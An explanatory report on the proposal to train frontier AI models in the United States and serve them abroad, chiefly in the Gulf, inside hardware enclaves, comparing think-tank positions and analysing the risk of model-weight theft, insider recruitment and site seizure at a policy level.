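# Training frontier AI models in the United States and serving them abroad inside secure enclaves

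## What training at home and serving abroad means

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that a developer sets by training. Training the most capable models takes months on tens of thousands of specialized chips, but running one copy of a finished model takes only a handful of chips. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's help.

Some American analysts would divide training and serving by country. Companies would train their most capable models in the United States, and data centers abroad, above all in the Gulf, would only run the finished models. The hardware in those data centers would hide the weights from the host state, which here means the country where the data center stands, including its government and state-owned companies. No single document lays out the whole scheme. Policy analysts have argued for training these models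 in the United States, while the proposal to hide the weights comes largely from security engineers.

### From training run to served model

Training starts with pretraining. The developer begins with random weights, has the model predict the next word across trillions of words of text, and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. Analysts measure the size of such a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which the company xAI trained on a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia chips and released in July 2025. During a run, the weights are held in the memory of the training chips, and the developer regularly saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, to storage.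 A thief would want the checkpoints too. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al. 2026), a research agenda by security specialists, lists them among the sensitive assets of the training pipeline, since each may represent months of computing.

Post-training then turns the raw model into a useful one. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. During this process, both the machines that produce the answers and the machines that adjust the weights hold copies of them. Frontier training means pretraining and post-training a model that is among the most capable.

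At the inference stage, when the model is in use, its weights no longer change. The operator loads a complete copy of them onto each group of chips that answers requests. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) served a model with 229 billion weights from four chips. They stored the weights in a four-bit format, so one copy is roughly 115 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A serving site with 10,000 such chips, all running that model in groups of four, would hold 2,500 copies. The best commercial models may well be larger, but they also have to be present in full wherever they run.

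Egan points out that laboratories have access to their new models before the public does, and can use them for experiments and to improve the training of the next generation. This inference is part of research and development, even though the chips do the same work as when they serve customers. Under the proposal, only inference for customers would clearly go abroad.

### Enclaves and attestation

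Companies have long encrypted data in storage and on the network. Model weights are harder to protect because, as Gekker and colleagues note, the chip must work on them in decrypted form. An enclave is a processor-protected area meant to keep them secure during that work. If the design holds, the machine's owner can neither read nor alter what is inside. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the owner's operating system never has, and recent Nvidia chips extend the protection to the graphics processors that do most of the computation and to the links between them. Engineers call the use of enclaves confidential computing. In technical papers, an enclave is often called a trusted execution environment.

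Attestation is a signed report from the hardware that identifies the chip and the software running on it. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so a developer in California can check a machine in Abu Dhabi before sending it the key that decrypts the weights.

The same equipment can protect different secrets for different people. A white paper that Anthropic wrote with the security firm Irregular describes inference systems that protect the users' inputs and outputs, the model's weights and architecture, or both. A foreign ministry with confidential files cares about the inputs and outputs, while an American developer renting space in that ministry's country cares about the weights, so they may have different protections in mind when they both praise confidential computing.

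### Why companies build abroad

American developers would need foreign sites less if they could build faster at home. Gas turbines and transformers have become scarce, and a backlog of projects is delaying grid connections and other approvals, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Developers have responded by planning on-site gas power plants for data centers, mostly in the United States, though many of these projects are still at an early stage. In *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, a scoping paper published in August 2026, the Washington think tank Brookings ranks the United States among the fastest countries in the world at bringing power to a new site, although getting connected can take years in parts of the country.

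Local opposition to data centers has grown quickly. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first statewide pause, which stops state permits for new large data centers for up to a year (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Maine's governor had vetoed a similar measure earlier in the year. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). Voters decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers during the year and chose tighter control in 46, according to a Ballotpedia count (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026).

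These votes are better evidence of the political mood than of lost capacity. New York had never attracted the largest data centers, and when Boise, Idaho, imposed its own moratorium on November 10, it had no pending applications for the kind of facility it was stopping. A company planning a site for 2029 will still see the votes as a warning.

Energy and money are the first attractions of serving models abroad, especially in the Gulf. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) lists low energy costs and the capital of sovereign wealth funds among the region's advantages. Both were part of the deal that OpenAI announced in *Introducing Stargate UAE* in May 2025, which paired a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi with investment by the United Arab Emirates in OpenAI's American sites. Lee wrote in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (November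 2026) that funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Gulf money can also pay for data centers in Texas, so it explains a data center in Abu Dhabi only where the investor wants one as part of the deal.

Distance also matters because latency, the delay between a request and its answer, grows with the length of the cable. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gave proximity to users as the main commercial reason for a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, from which American cloud companies could serve the nearly half of the world's people who live within 3,200 kilometers. The argument is good for a voice assistant but weaker for a model that spends minutes reasoning before it answers, since an extra fraction of a second on the network makes little difference.

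Some customers also want their data kept inside the country, regardless of the delay. Saudi and Emirati data rules already leaned toward in-country hosting for government bodies and regulated industries, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a national security publication. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, recommends that the US government's AI export promotion program address this demand by offering packages that combine local data centers and confidential computing.

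Of these reasons, latency and data-residency rules favor moving inference abroad but give no reason to move pretraining. Cheap power, quick permits and patient capital attract any large data center, and training is the easiest workload to move because, as Brookings notes, it depends far less on location. The economics therefore support serving models in the Gulf but not keeping training in the United States, because companies also have a reason to train in the Gulf unless they are restricted.

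### The Brookings question

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East, an attack Brookings describes at the start of its paper. By September the Emirates were revising the plan for the five-gigawatt campus and rethinking how and where to build critical infrastructure, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The war and these revisions make the 2025 announcements a poor guide to what will exist in a few years.

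Brookings does not conclude that American companies should stay home. They already build overseas, and the paper treats a simple yes or no as the wrong thing to argue about. Its question is which assets and workloads may go to which countries, and on what conditions. The answer would depend on who operates the site, what runs there and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States. The paper poses this question without answering it; further papers are to follow over nine months. (Google.org, the philanthropic arm of a company that builds data centers, funds the project.)

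It lists four kinds of risk. Someone could steal weights or tamper with a system. A host government could use its laws to compel a company to disclose data or change its operations. If enough computing moved abroad, the host would gain leverage that Washington could undo only with great difficulty. A missile or drone could destroy the site. Enclaves address theft and some forms of tampering. Keeping training at home would limit the host's leverage, since the machines that train the next model would stay out of its reach. Neither measure changes the host's laws or protects the site from physical attack.

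### Two promises

The proposal is essentially a promise that the host cannot take the model weights and that frontier training does not happen abroad.

The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, warns that local operators or state actors with physical or administrative access to a foreign data center may be able to extract a model's weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes beyond enclaves in ordinary data centers. It describes facilities built from the start solely for inference and intended to protect trained models from the most advanced states.

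Egan is the clearest advocate of keeping training at home, though she doesn't propose keeping all of it on American soil. She wants the frontier of training kept in the United States "and its closest allies", with Australia and the United Kingdom as partners at the frontier. The Gulf states would get secure data centers, with safeguards to keep them from overtaking the American lead in computing. Theft isn't her only concern, because a large training cluster lets its owner make the next model, while a thief gets only one model that will age.

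Even good enclaves would not deliver both promises at once, because an enclave hides a computation without limiting what that computation may be. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing company, ran both inference and training inside enclaves on a single machine with eight Nvidia chips. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed, and training lost 10 to 13 percent. They assumed the enclaves were secure and measured only the slowdown, and one machine is far smaller than a frontier cluster. But the result shows that the hardware can run training inside an enclave. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also lists model training in the cloud among the uses of the technology. CNAS (2026) even recommends confidential computing to foreign governments as a way to train and fine-tune models on sensitive data without revealing it to the cloud provider.

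The developer can withhold the key to its weights from any machine whose attestation it does not accept. But if a data center in the Gulf serves an American model inside flawless enclaves, its operator could still shut down the inference software and load its own training program. That program contains no American weights, so it needs no key from the developer. The American weights would remain protected while the chips trained a model for the host.

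An American company could also break the training promise by running post-training or research experiments at its foreign site without the host knowing. Brookings counts inference for research, along with training, as development of frontier models, so by its definition a site could be doing the sensitive work without ever updating a model's weights. The better an enclave hides a computation from the host, the less an outside inspector can see of it too. Attestation might help if some authority required reports from all the chips and knew how to judge the software named in them. That would be a system for policing chips, which is a different task from protecting one company's weights.

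A company could also keep its promise to train in the United States but fail to protect the weights, for example by training every model in Virginia and serving them from poorly secured machines overseas.

Training models at home and serving them abroad raises three questions. What does the split protect, if every serving site abroad holds working copies of the model? Can anyone enforce it, when the chips that serve a model can also train one? Will the host countries accept it? OpenAI presented its Abu Dhabi project as part of an effort to help governments build "sovereign AI capability", and a state that has paid for the power plant and the buildings may expect that capability to include training its own models.

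## What policy papers propose

In December 2024, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published a survey of the debate over how widely the United States should share its AI. It drew on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials, some of them in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, and grouped the answers into three strategies: control, which would confine the most advanced technology to a small group of allies; diffusion, which would sell it quickly and almost everywhere; and leverage, which would trade it for concessions. Most later proposals fall between control and diffusion, and they disagree about the criteria for allowing a data center abroad.

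### Control

The club would certainly include Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which share intelligence with the United States, and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. It would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Supporters of control want the members to keep "physical control of the means to develop and deploy" the best systems, so they would oppose a data center in Riyadh that only served models to users as much as one that trained them. They would use export licenses for chips, large clusters and model weights, and possibly limits on the work Americans may do for foreign AI projects.

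The Carnegie article credits the clearest statement of this view to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose long essay *Situational Awareness* appeared in June 2024. In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he argues that the clusters companies were then planning may be the ones on which artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work, is "trained and run". He wants them in America or close democratic allies, and he makes no exception for inference. He contrasts these clusters with ones that merely run consumer products, but argues that a site planned for products may end up running something far more powerful.

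One policy paper gives three reasons for keeping AI clusters out of the Gulf. A host country could steal the model weights, which is easier with physical access to the machines. It could seize the data center and use it to build or run advanced AI. It could also use the implicit threat of either to get what it wants. Good secure enclaves would protect against theft of the weights but would not prevent the host from seizing the data center.

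Aschenbrenner is less concerned about making chips abroad than about running advanced AI there. He compares foreign chip factories to foreign uranium deposits, and a foreign data center running advanced AI to nuclear weapons built and stored abroad. The comparison explains why he treats inference no differently from training, since a warhead is dangerous wherever it is stored. But the United States has kept nuclear weapons in allied countries for decades, under American guard and behind coded locks. That arrangement resembles serving a model from a secure enclave abroad, a parallel he may not have intended.

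The Carnegie article adds historical parallels, including Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 and the Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015. The Twitter case is the closer match because it involved a Gulf state stealing information from an American technology company. Suez is a weaker parallel because a canal keeps working under its new owner, while a seized data center would lose its supply of new chips and model updates. The data center could still be used to do a lot of damage before its hardware aged.

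Control also depends on America being able to build enough at home. Aschenbrenner thought it could, by burning natural gas. He estimated that a 100-gigawatt cluster would need about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion worth of power plants, and he expected turbines and generators to be the harder part, as they have been. *The Compute Coalition*, a later Carnegie paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports waits of two to three years or more for large turbines, and one of the biggest manufacturers has sold out through 2028.

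One paper concludes that the United States cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone and should build it with other democracies. Its financial model compares a 100-megawatt data center across ten countries. In the model, a one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million over its life, more than if its electricity price doubled. The United Arab Emirates ranks first and the United States second, largely because a typical project takes about 22 months in the Emirates and 24 in the United States. The ranking doesn't account for the war with Iran. If the war delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the Emirates would fall to sixth.

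Phillips-Robins and colleagues would still work with the Gulf states, but would not rely on them heavily. They cite the Gulf governments' ties to China and interest in surveillance, as well as the risk of attack. These concerns apply as much to sites that serve models as to sites that train them. Their group of partner countries is broader, since it includes India, and is less sharply separated from other countries.

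### Diffusion and leverage

Supporters of diffusion think such limits will hurt the country that imposes them. They argue that American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign competitors grow, and that Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mainly shrank the market for British firms. Chip companies and investors hold this view for commercial reasons, but so do independent analysts who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. If adoption takes decades, a lead of a year or two at the frontier matters less than whose technology everyone else uses.

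Some policy papers argue that inference is the AI work the United States has most reason to place abroad. Serving a model may require fewer of the best chips than training one, so China could compete in inference first. If American companies refuse to run data centers inside a country, a Chinese company can offer its government better service and more sovereignty than a distant American cloud could. This argument supports serving models abroad, but its proponents would mostly reject keeping training in the United States.

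The Chinese alternative is still weak at the scale of the Gulf projects, so a government that wants a gigawatt of computing has to deal with Washington. The Institute for Progress (IFP) cites estimates that China produced between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, and puts the figure for American vendors at roughly 11 million. China does better with small systems, and may be an option for a ministry that wants a private chatbot. Huawei and the Chinese company iFlytek advertise a cabinet of 16 chips with software and models included. They list nearly 70 countries as sales destinations, though it is unclear whether they have sold any cabinets abroad.

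The leverage strategy depends on that scarcity. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would use it only for AI security. In return for chips or weights, a country might have to report AI incidents, protect weights from theft and check who is renting its data centers. Others would ask for unrelated favors, such as votes at the United Nations. Washington risks giving away a strategic technology if it asks for too little in return, or losing the customer if it asks for too much.

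Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* applies the strategy to the May 2025 agreements. A preliminary deal would let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 20 percent going to G42, an Emirati technology company, and the rest to American companies operating there. The article suggests asking the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI companies, replace Chinese cloud providers in government systems, and invest as much in American data centers as American companies invest in Gulf ones. None of these conditions restricts what the chips may be used to compute, so G42 could meet all of them and still train a large model on its 100,000 chips a year.

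### A limit on size

Egan proposes combining control with diffusion. The United States would keep control of the world's largest AI clusters, while American companies would supply partners everywhere with "subfrontier" computing, meaning anything below that level.

Egan argues for exporting because data centers are hard to replace. A government can swap one model for another fairly easily, but it will hesitate to rip out chips and buildings. She points to the Chinese company Huawei, whose telephone equipment had spread through many countries before the United States and its allies reacted. The British operator BT estimated that removing it would cost about $646 million over five years. Egan wants American companies to become the entrenched suppliers this time. She also proposes helping partners obtain useful AI applications so that they feel less need for frontier computing of their own,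 which assumes that governments care more about using AI than about building it.

The advantage of a size limit is that inspectors can see a large data center and estimate its power consumption. But the limit moves as frontier training runs grow. According to figures Egan cites, the computing used to train notable models doubles roughly every five and a half months. If that continued for two years, the largest training run would be about twenty times the size of today's. She also cites an estimate that training a leading model may take five gigawatts by 2030, the planned capacity of the entire Abu Dhabi campus. Each building there might count as subfrontier even if the campus as a whole did not.

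Egan's rule is that frontier training should stay in the United States and its closest allies. A huge cluster in Abu Dhabi would break that rule if it trained a frontier model, even if its owner and operator were American.

### Enclaves, operators and safeguards

Kody McKinley, a veteran of US Army special operations and military cyber operations, wants American-backed data centers in the Gulf because he thinks they can do some of the work that military bases used to do. His War on the Rocks essay *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) proposes a standard contract for them. Frontier weights would stay in enclaves tied to specific hardware, with independent attestation. American auditors could read logs of every access to the weights. If a banned supplier or person touched the system, the site's computing quota would shrink automatically until someone verified a fix.

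McKinley comes closest to the security half of the proposal, but he doesn't distinguish training from serving. He wants the chips to report where they are, who is running them and when their work crosses "red lines", which he doesn't specify. If frontier training were a red line, his contract would amount to nearly the whole proposal. His auditors would then have to recognize training from the attestation reports, since the enclaves hide the work itself.

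IFP's proposals, which began as advice to the Commerce Department on the AI export program, use confidential computing differently, mainly to protect the customer's data. One exception is a testing kit that would protect the model's weights. A government could use it to evaluate a closed American model on its own premises without getting direct access to the weights. Google already offers a product that hosts models on customers' premises and uses confidential computing in this way.

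IFP also says baseline security rules should protect frontier weights, but none of the rules in its appendix deals specifically with weights or requires an enclave. Exporters would submit security plans, keep records, accept audits and promise not to resell the chips. For risky destinations, they might also have to meet stricter federal security standards and verify where the chips are.

IFP relies most on the operator. For countries that are not close allies, it prefers American-run cloud services to direct chip sales, because an American operator can check its customers, keep records of how they use the computing and cut them off. A company that sells the chips outright gives up that visibility and control. The operator's nationality is a practical test because a contract can name the operator, and American companies already run more than a quarter of the AI data centers outside the United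 States.

The test is only as reliable as the operator's control of the site. In Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025), an analyst named Goodrich expected American companies to remain the largest users of chips in the Middle East, but questioned how much control that would give them over equipment thousands of miles away. Ownership can also shift gradually. *AI Oases* (Fort and Mulani, 2025) proposes that the US committee that reviews foreign investment monitor joint ventures with Gulf companies to keep American stakes and voting rights from shrinking.

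Fort and Mulani think both Gulf governments are hedging between Washington and Beijing, but would still cooperate with them. They ask the Commerce Department to require technical safeguards for data centers, for the development and testing of models, and for customers' use of those models. Unlike Egan, they allow for model development at Gulf sites and try to secure it. They also propose joint research on AI security and shared technical standards, which would give the hosts more expertise as well as more computing.

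### One site, several answers

Suppose an American cloud company runs a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. During the day, most of its chips serve an American developer's best model to customers in Europe, Africa and Asia. At night, when demand falls, the developer uses some of the idle chips to post-train the next version with reinforcement learning. The weights stay inside enclaves throughout, and the enclaves work as intended.

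None of these authors has ruled on such a case, so the answers below are inferences from the rules they propose.

| Author | What decides the case | Serving the model | Post-training the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Location | No | No |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | The host's political system and the Gulf's share of the total | Yes, if the Gulf's share stays modest | Unclear |
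| Egan | Size of the cluster and place of frontier training | Yes, with safeguards | Probably no |
| McKinley | Enclaves, audits and "red lines" | Yes | Yes, unless it crosses a red line |
| IFP | Who operates the site | Yes | Probably yes |
| Fort and Mulani | Safeguards at each stage | Yes | Yes, with safeguards |

Supporters of diffusion would approve both uses with few conditions, and supporters of leverage would first ask what the Emirates were offering in return.

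Egan's answer is the hardest to work out. One gigawatt is about the size that Aschenbrenner projected for the largest training cluster of 2026, and one-fifth of the power that a leading training run may need by 2030. The same building could be at the frontier when it opens and well below it a few years later. But post-training doesn't need the whole building, so a developer could pretrain a model in Texas and post-train it in Abu Dhabi on a tenth of the chips. The site would then pass a size test while doing some of the work that produces a frontier model. To prevent this, Egan would have to apply her rule about where training happens to post-training as well as pretraining.

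The proposals' rules overlap little, so changing one fact about the arrangement affects each differently. If the developer moved its post-training to Virginia, that would remove Egan's main objection but not Aschenbrenner's. If G42 took over the site, it would no longer have the American operator that IFP's preferred arrangement requires, even if the chips did the same work. If the company moved the site to Australia, Aschenbrenner would probably accept it, and so would Egan, who wants Australia as a partner at the frontier. If the company turned off the enclaves, the site would fail McKinley's central condition, but IFP might still accept other protection for the weights.

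The full proposal would combine Egan's rule about where frontier training happens with McKinley's rule about how to hold the weights. None of these papers combines the two, and Brookings has not yet proposed its own division. Anyone combining the rules would have to decide whether the developer in Abu Dhabi may use its idle chips at night and who would check how it uses them.

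## Threat analysis of the weight copies held abroad

If the developer left its spare chips in Abu Dhabi idle at night, the site would only serve customers. Most of what a thief might want from an AI company would then be in the United States, but a complete copy of the released model would still be in Abu Dhabi.

### What lies at each site

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies against the most capable states, lists four kinds of asset: the most capable models, the research and software that would help someone build similar ones, the inputs to the company's systems, and the outputs. The table below divides a longer list of assets by location, assuming that the foreign site does no training or research.

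| Asset | Training site in the United States | Serving site abroad | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the released model | Yes | Yes, complete and in many copies | Run the model, remove its safeguards or train it further |
| Checkpoints | Yes | No | Continue the training from that point |
| Unreleased models | Yes | No | Use a better model than the public has |
| Training code | Yes | No | Train similar models |
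| Training data | Yes | No, apart from customer conversations that the developer may later train on | Train similar models, or corrupt the next one |
| Research results | Partly; much is in offices and in people's heads | Little beyond the model's architecture | Skip expensive experiments |
| Serving software | Yes, for reinforcement learning and research | Yes | Serve models more cheaply |
| Customers' questions and the model's answers | Few | Yes | Spy on customers, or train an imitation |

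Keeping training in the United States protects the developer's next model more than its current one. Thiergart and colleagues expect laboratories to get more and more of a model's value from using it in their own research, and less from selling access to it. If they are right, the most valuable model at any time will be one that the public cannot yet use. That model would still be in the United States, so a thief in Abu Dhabi would have to wait until the developer began selling access to it.

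Serving also exposes weights in a way that training does not. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, point out that weights in training change constantly and stay in a few closely managed clusters. A released model's weights are fixed, and many copies of them stay for long periods in the memory of machines that belong to someone else. An attacker who captures part of a copy can return days later for the rest, because the weights will not have changed. Training checkpoints on disk don't change either, so the contrast is only partial.

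Research results are far harder to contain than weights because, according to a RAND report on protecting them, they are spread across code, documents, conversations and the expertise of staff. Training in Texas keeps the training code off foreign machines, but a researcher who changes employers takes much of the knowledge along. Anyone who can read the released weights can also learn the model's architecture, meaning the size and arrangement of its layers.

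### Counting the copies

Take a model the size of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 with weights that anyone can download. The model's description page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, another word for weights, in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, one copy takes

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. The best closed American models may be larger or smaller, since their developers generally do not publish the sizes.

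We assume the site has 35,000 chips. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, from November 2025, allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so the site would have about 486 racks. The graphics processors in each rack have 20 terabytes of memory, enough for as many as 14 copies of the weights, but operators need much of that memory for customers' conversations. If the operator spread one copy across each rack, the site would hold 486 copies. With eight chips per copy, each rack would hold nine copies and the site more than 4,300.

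Nobody has published a figure for the chance that someone steals weights from a rack. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it is 0.1 percent a year and that what happens to one rack has no bearing on the others. Each rack then has a 99.9 percent chance of getting through the year safely, and the chance that all 486 do so is 0.999 multiplied by itself 486 times. The chance of at least one theft is

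1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴⁸⁶ ≈ 0.385,

or about 38.5 percent. One theft is enough, because all the copies are the same. The result depends heavily on the guess: 0.01 percent per rack gives about 5 percent for the site, and 1 percent gives about 99 percent.

The formula fails when one flaw affects every rack. Racks at a site like this have the same chips and firmware, and probably the same serving software. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance each year of finding a way to break that common design, and has no other way in, the site has a 5 percent chance each year of losing the weights, whether it has one rack or 486. Removing half the racks would not lower that risk, because the attack works on all of them or none.

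A real site would face both kinds of danger. If *q* is the chance that someone finds and uses a shared flaw, *p* the separate chance for each rack and *n* the number of racks, the chance of theft is

1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *q* at 5 percent and *p* at 0.1 percent, the total risk from the 486 racks is about 42 percent, and most of it comes from the number of racks. With *p* at 0.001 percent, the total is about 5.5 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. Better guards and locks lower *p*, which makes the number of copies matter less.

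Even if all the servers share the same flaw, their number can still matter if the attacker needs an hour alone with one of them. A site with thousands of servers has more broken parts and repair visits, which give an attacker more chances to take a server away for an afternoon.

To guard against shared flaws, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different makers, one after the other, on links between facilities, so that an attacker has to defeat both. Splitting the racks between two companies' chips would instead weaken security, because a thief could choose the weaker kind. The blogger elsiejang1 argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that security depends on the least secure chip and data center running the model, which implies that adding one careless site would do more harm than adding a hundred racks at a good one.

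### Who might take the weights

Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts, with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Few governments could mount such an attack, but a host government might not need to, because the machines are already inside its borders. It can station people in the building and use the legal powers that Brookings warns about. Physical access matters for enclaves in particular because commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to withstand.

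The host also has a lot to lose. If the US government discovered a theft, it could stop exporting chips to the host, and the developer could stop sending new models. The risk of these losses would deter a host only if it expected to be caught, and a theft could be hard to detect because copying weights leaves the originals in place.

A third country's spies would have less access but also less to lose. American analysts worry mostly about China, whose access to advanced chips the United States already restricts. According to the Carnegie Endowment article, the Gulf states are more hospitable to Chinese espionage than close American allies and have much weaker intelligence sharing and insider-threat programs. Yusuf Mahmood, then at RAND, told the news site Transformer that weights would be "significantly harder" to secure abroad. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, told it that China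 would find it much easier to steal models trained abroad, partly because American intelligence agencies can do less there to investigate and prevent theft. That reason applies equally to a site that only serves models. These are expert judgments, and no one has published theft rates by country to check them against.

A host government that has spent billions on a data center has good reason to keep Chinese spies out of it, if only to keep its supply of chips. But it might also sell or trade China access. An American company would have trouble telling which the host was doing, because it would depend on the host's police and security services for much of its information.

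Seizure is the most overt kind of attack. According to a RAND newsletter, RAND's study of attacks on weights covers methods ranging from tricking employees to a military takeover. Besides Suez, the Carnegie article cites Iran and Saudi Arabia, which nationalized American and British oil interests in the 1950s. A seized enclave might keep answering questions as long as it had power and a valid key. If it restarted, it would need the key again, and the developer could refuse to send it.

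After a seizure, the host's engineers would nevertheless have unlimited time with hundreds of racks and, unlike a secret thief, no need to hide the damage. They could destroy 485 racks while learning how to extract the weights from one more. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that detect tampering and erase their secrets, which would make extraction harder.

### The Saudi agents at Twitter

The other way in is through an employee. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* describes a federal complaint alleging that, between November 2014 and May 2015, Saudi officials and a go-between persuaded two Twitter employees to use their own work credentials to look up private information about users. The officials allegedly wanted the email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses and birth dates of people who had criticized the Saudi government.

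One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. A Saudi official gave him a watch worth about $42,000 and sent two payments of $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in his father's name. A jury convicted him in August 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to 42 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a document because prosecutors had tried that charge in the wrong state. The ruling did not affect his conviction for acting as a foreign agent, according to the Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

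Prosecutors accused the other employee, Ali Alzabarah, of looking into thousands of accounts, the news site Middle East Eye reported. He has never stood trial. According to the complaint, he left the United States the day after Twitter's managers confronted him and resigned by email on the way. Back in Saudi Arabia, he found a job where he continued to work for the kingdom.

Abouammo worked in San Francisco, at the headquarters of an American company that a Gulf government infiltrated for less than $250,000. Keeping a machine in the United States therefore does not protect it from a foreign state that can recruit the staff. This makes the case weaker evidence against foreign sites than the Carnegie article suggests, although the article's claim that such an operation would be easier on Saudi soil is plausible. The FBI questioned Abouammo at home in Seattle and arrested him there, whereas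 local suspects at a data center in Riyadh would already be in Saudi Arabia, where Alzabarah fled.

User records are also much easier to take than weights. An employee can read out a phone number, while 1.4 terabytes of weights have to leave over a network or on a drive. Thiergart and colleagues propose limiting the speed of outgoing connections so that sending out a full copy would take too long.

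An enclave would have stopped the method used at Twitter, since an ordinary employee's credentials would not open it. But someone at the developer must approve the software that runs in the enclave and decide which machines get the key, and a foreign government would try to recruit that person. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorize critical operations on the most sensitive models, so a government would have to bribe at least twice as many people. Those people could all work in California, no matter where the chips were.

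### What foreign copies add to the risk at home

American sites are not safe either. The task force behind the SL5 standard hopes to make that level of protection achievable by 2028 or 2029, so laboratories do not have it now. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that leading laboratories were not protected against states that made them a priority target. It also mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design, an insider theft that involved no foreign data center.

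The public record probably leaves out some security incidents, because most AI companies do not have to report them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recounts that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. Without a reliable count of thefts in the United States, nobody can measure how much greater the risk would be at a foreign site.

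Let *h* be the yearly chance that someone steals the weights in the United States and *f* the chance that someone steals them from a foreign site. If the two are independent, the foreign site adds *f*(1 − *h*) to the total yearly chance of theft. Suppose *f* is 5 percent. If *h* is 50 percent, opening the foreign site raises the total from 50 to 52.5 percent. If *h* is only 2 percent, the total more than triples, from 2 to 6.9 percent. So foreign copies add the most risk for a developer that has already secured its American sites. A developer with poor security at home would gain more from fixing that than from keeping its weights out of foreign sites.

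A flaw in the chips would change the risk assessment, because chips in both Virginia and Abu Dhabi would have it. The two places differ in who can get close enough to exploit it.

The sum also treats all thefts as equal. If China had already stolen a model from a site in Virginia, a later theft by the Emirati government in Abu Dhabi would still put the weights in a second government's hands. For an American official who cares only about China, the foreign site adds risk mainly by giving Chinese spies an easier target. An official who also wants to limit how many states have their own frontier model has reason to worry about theft by the host as well.

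### How long stolen weights keep their value

Even a thief with very few chips could use stolen weights. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed version of K3, runs on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Serving millions of people or running thousands of automated researchers would take far more chips, so a state with a large stock of them could do more with the same weights.

The value of stolen weights falls as other models catch up. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's K3 might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. In Moonshot AI's comparisons from July 2026, K3 scored 93.5 percent on graduate-level science questions, against 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On a software engineering test, it scored 67.5, against 73.0 and 70.0. A thief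 who wanted a model for ordinary office work or programming would have gained little that month over someone who waited and downloaded K3.

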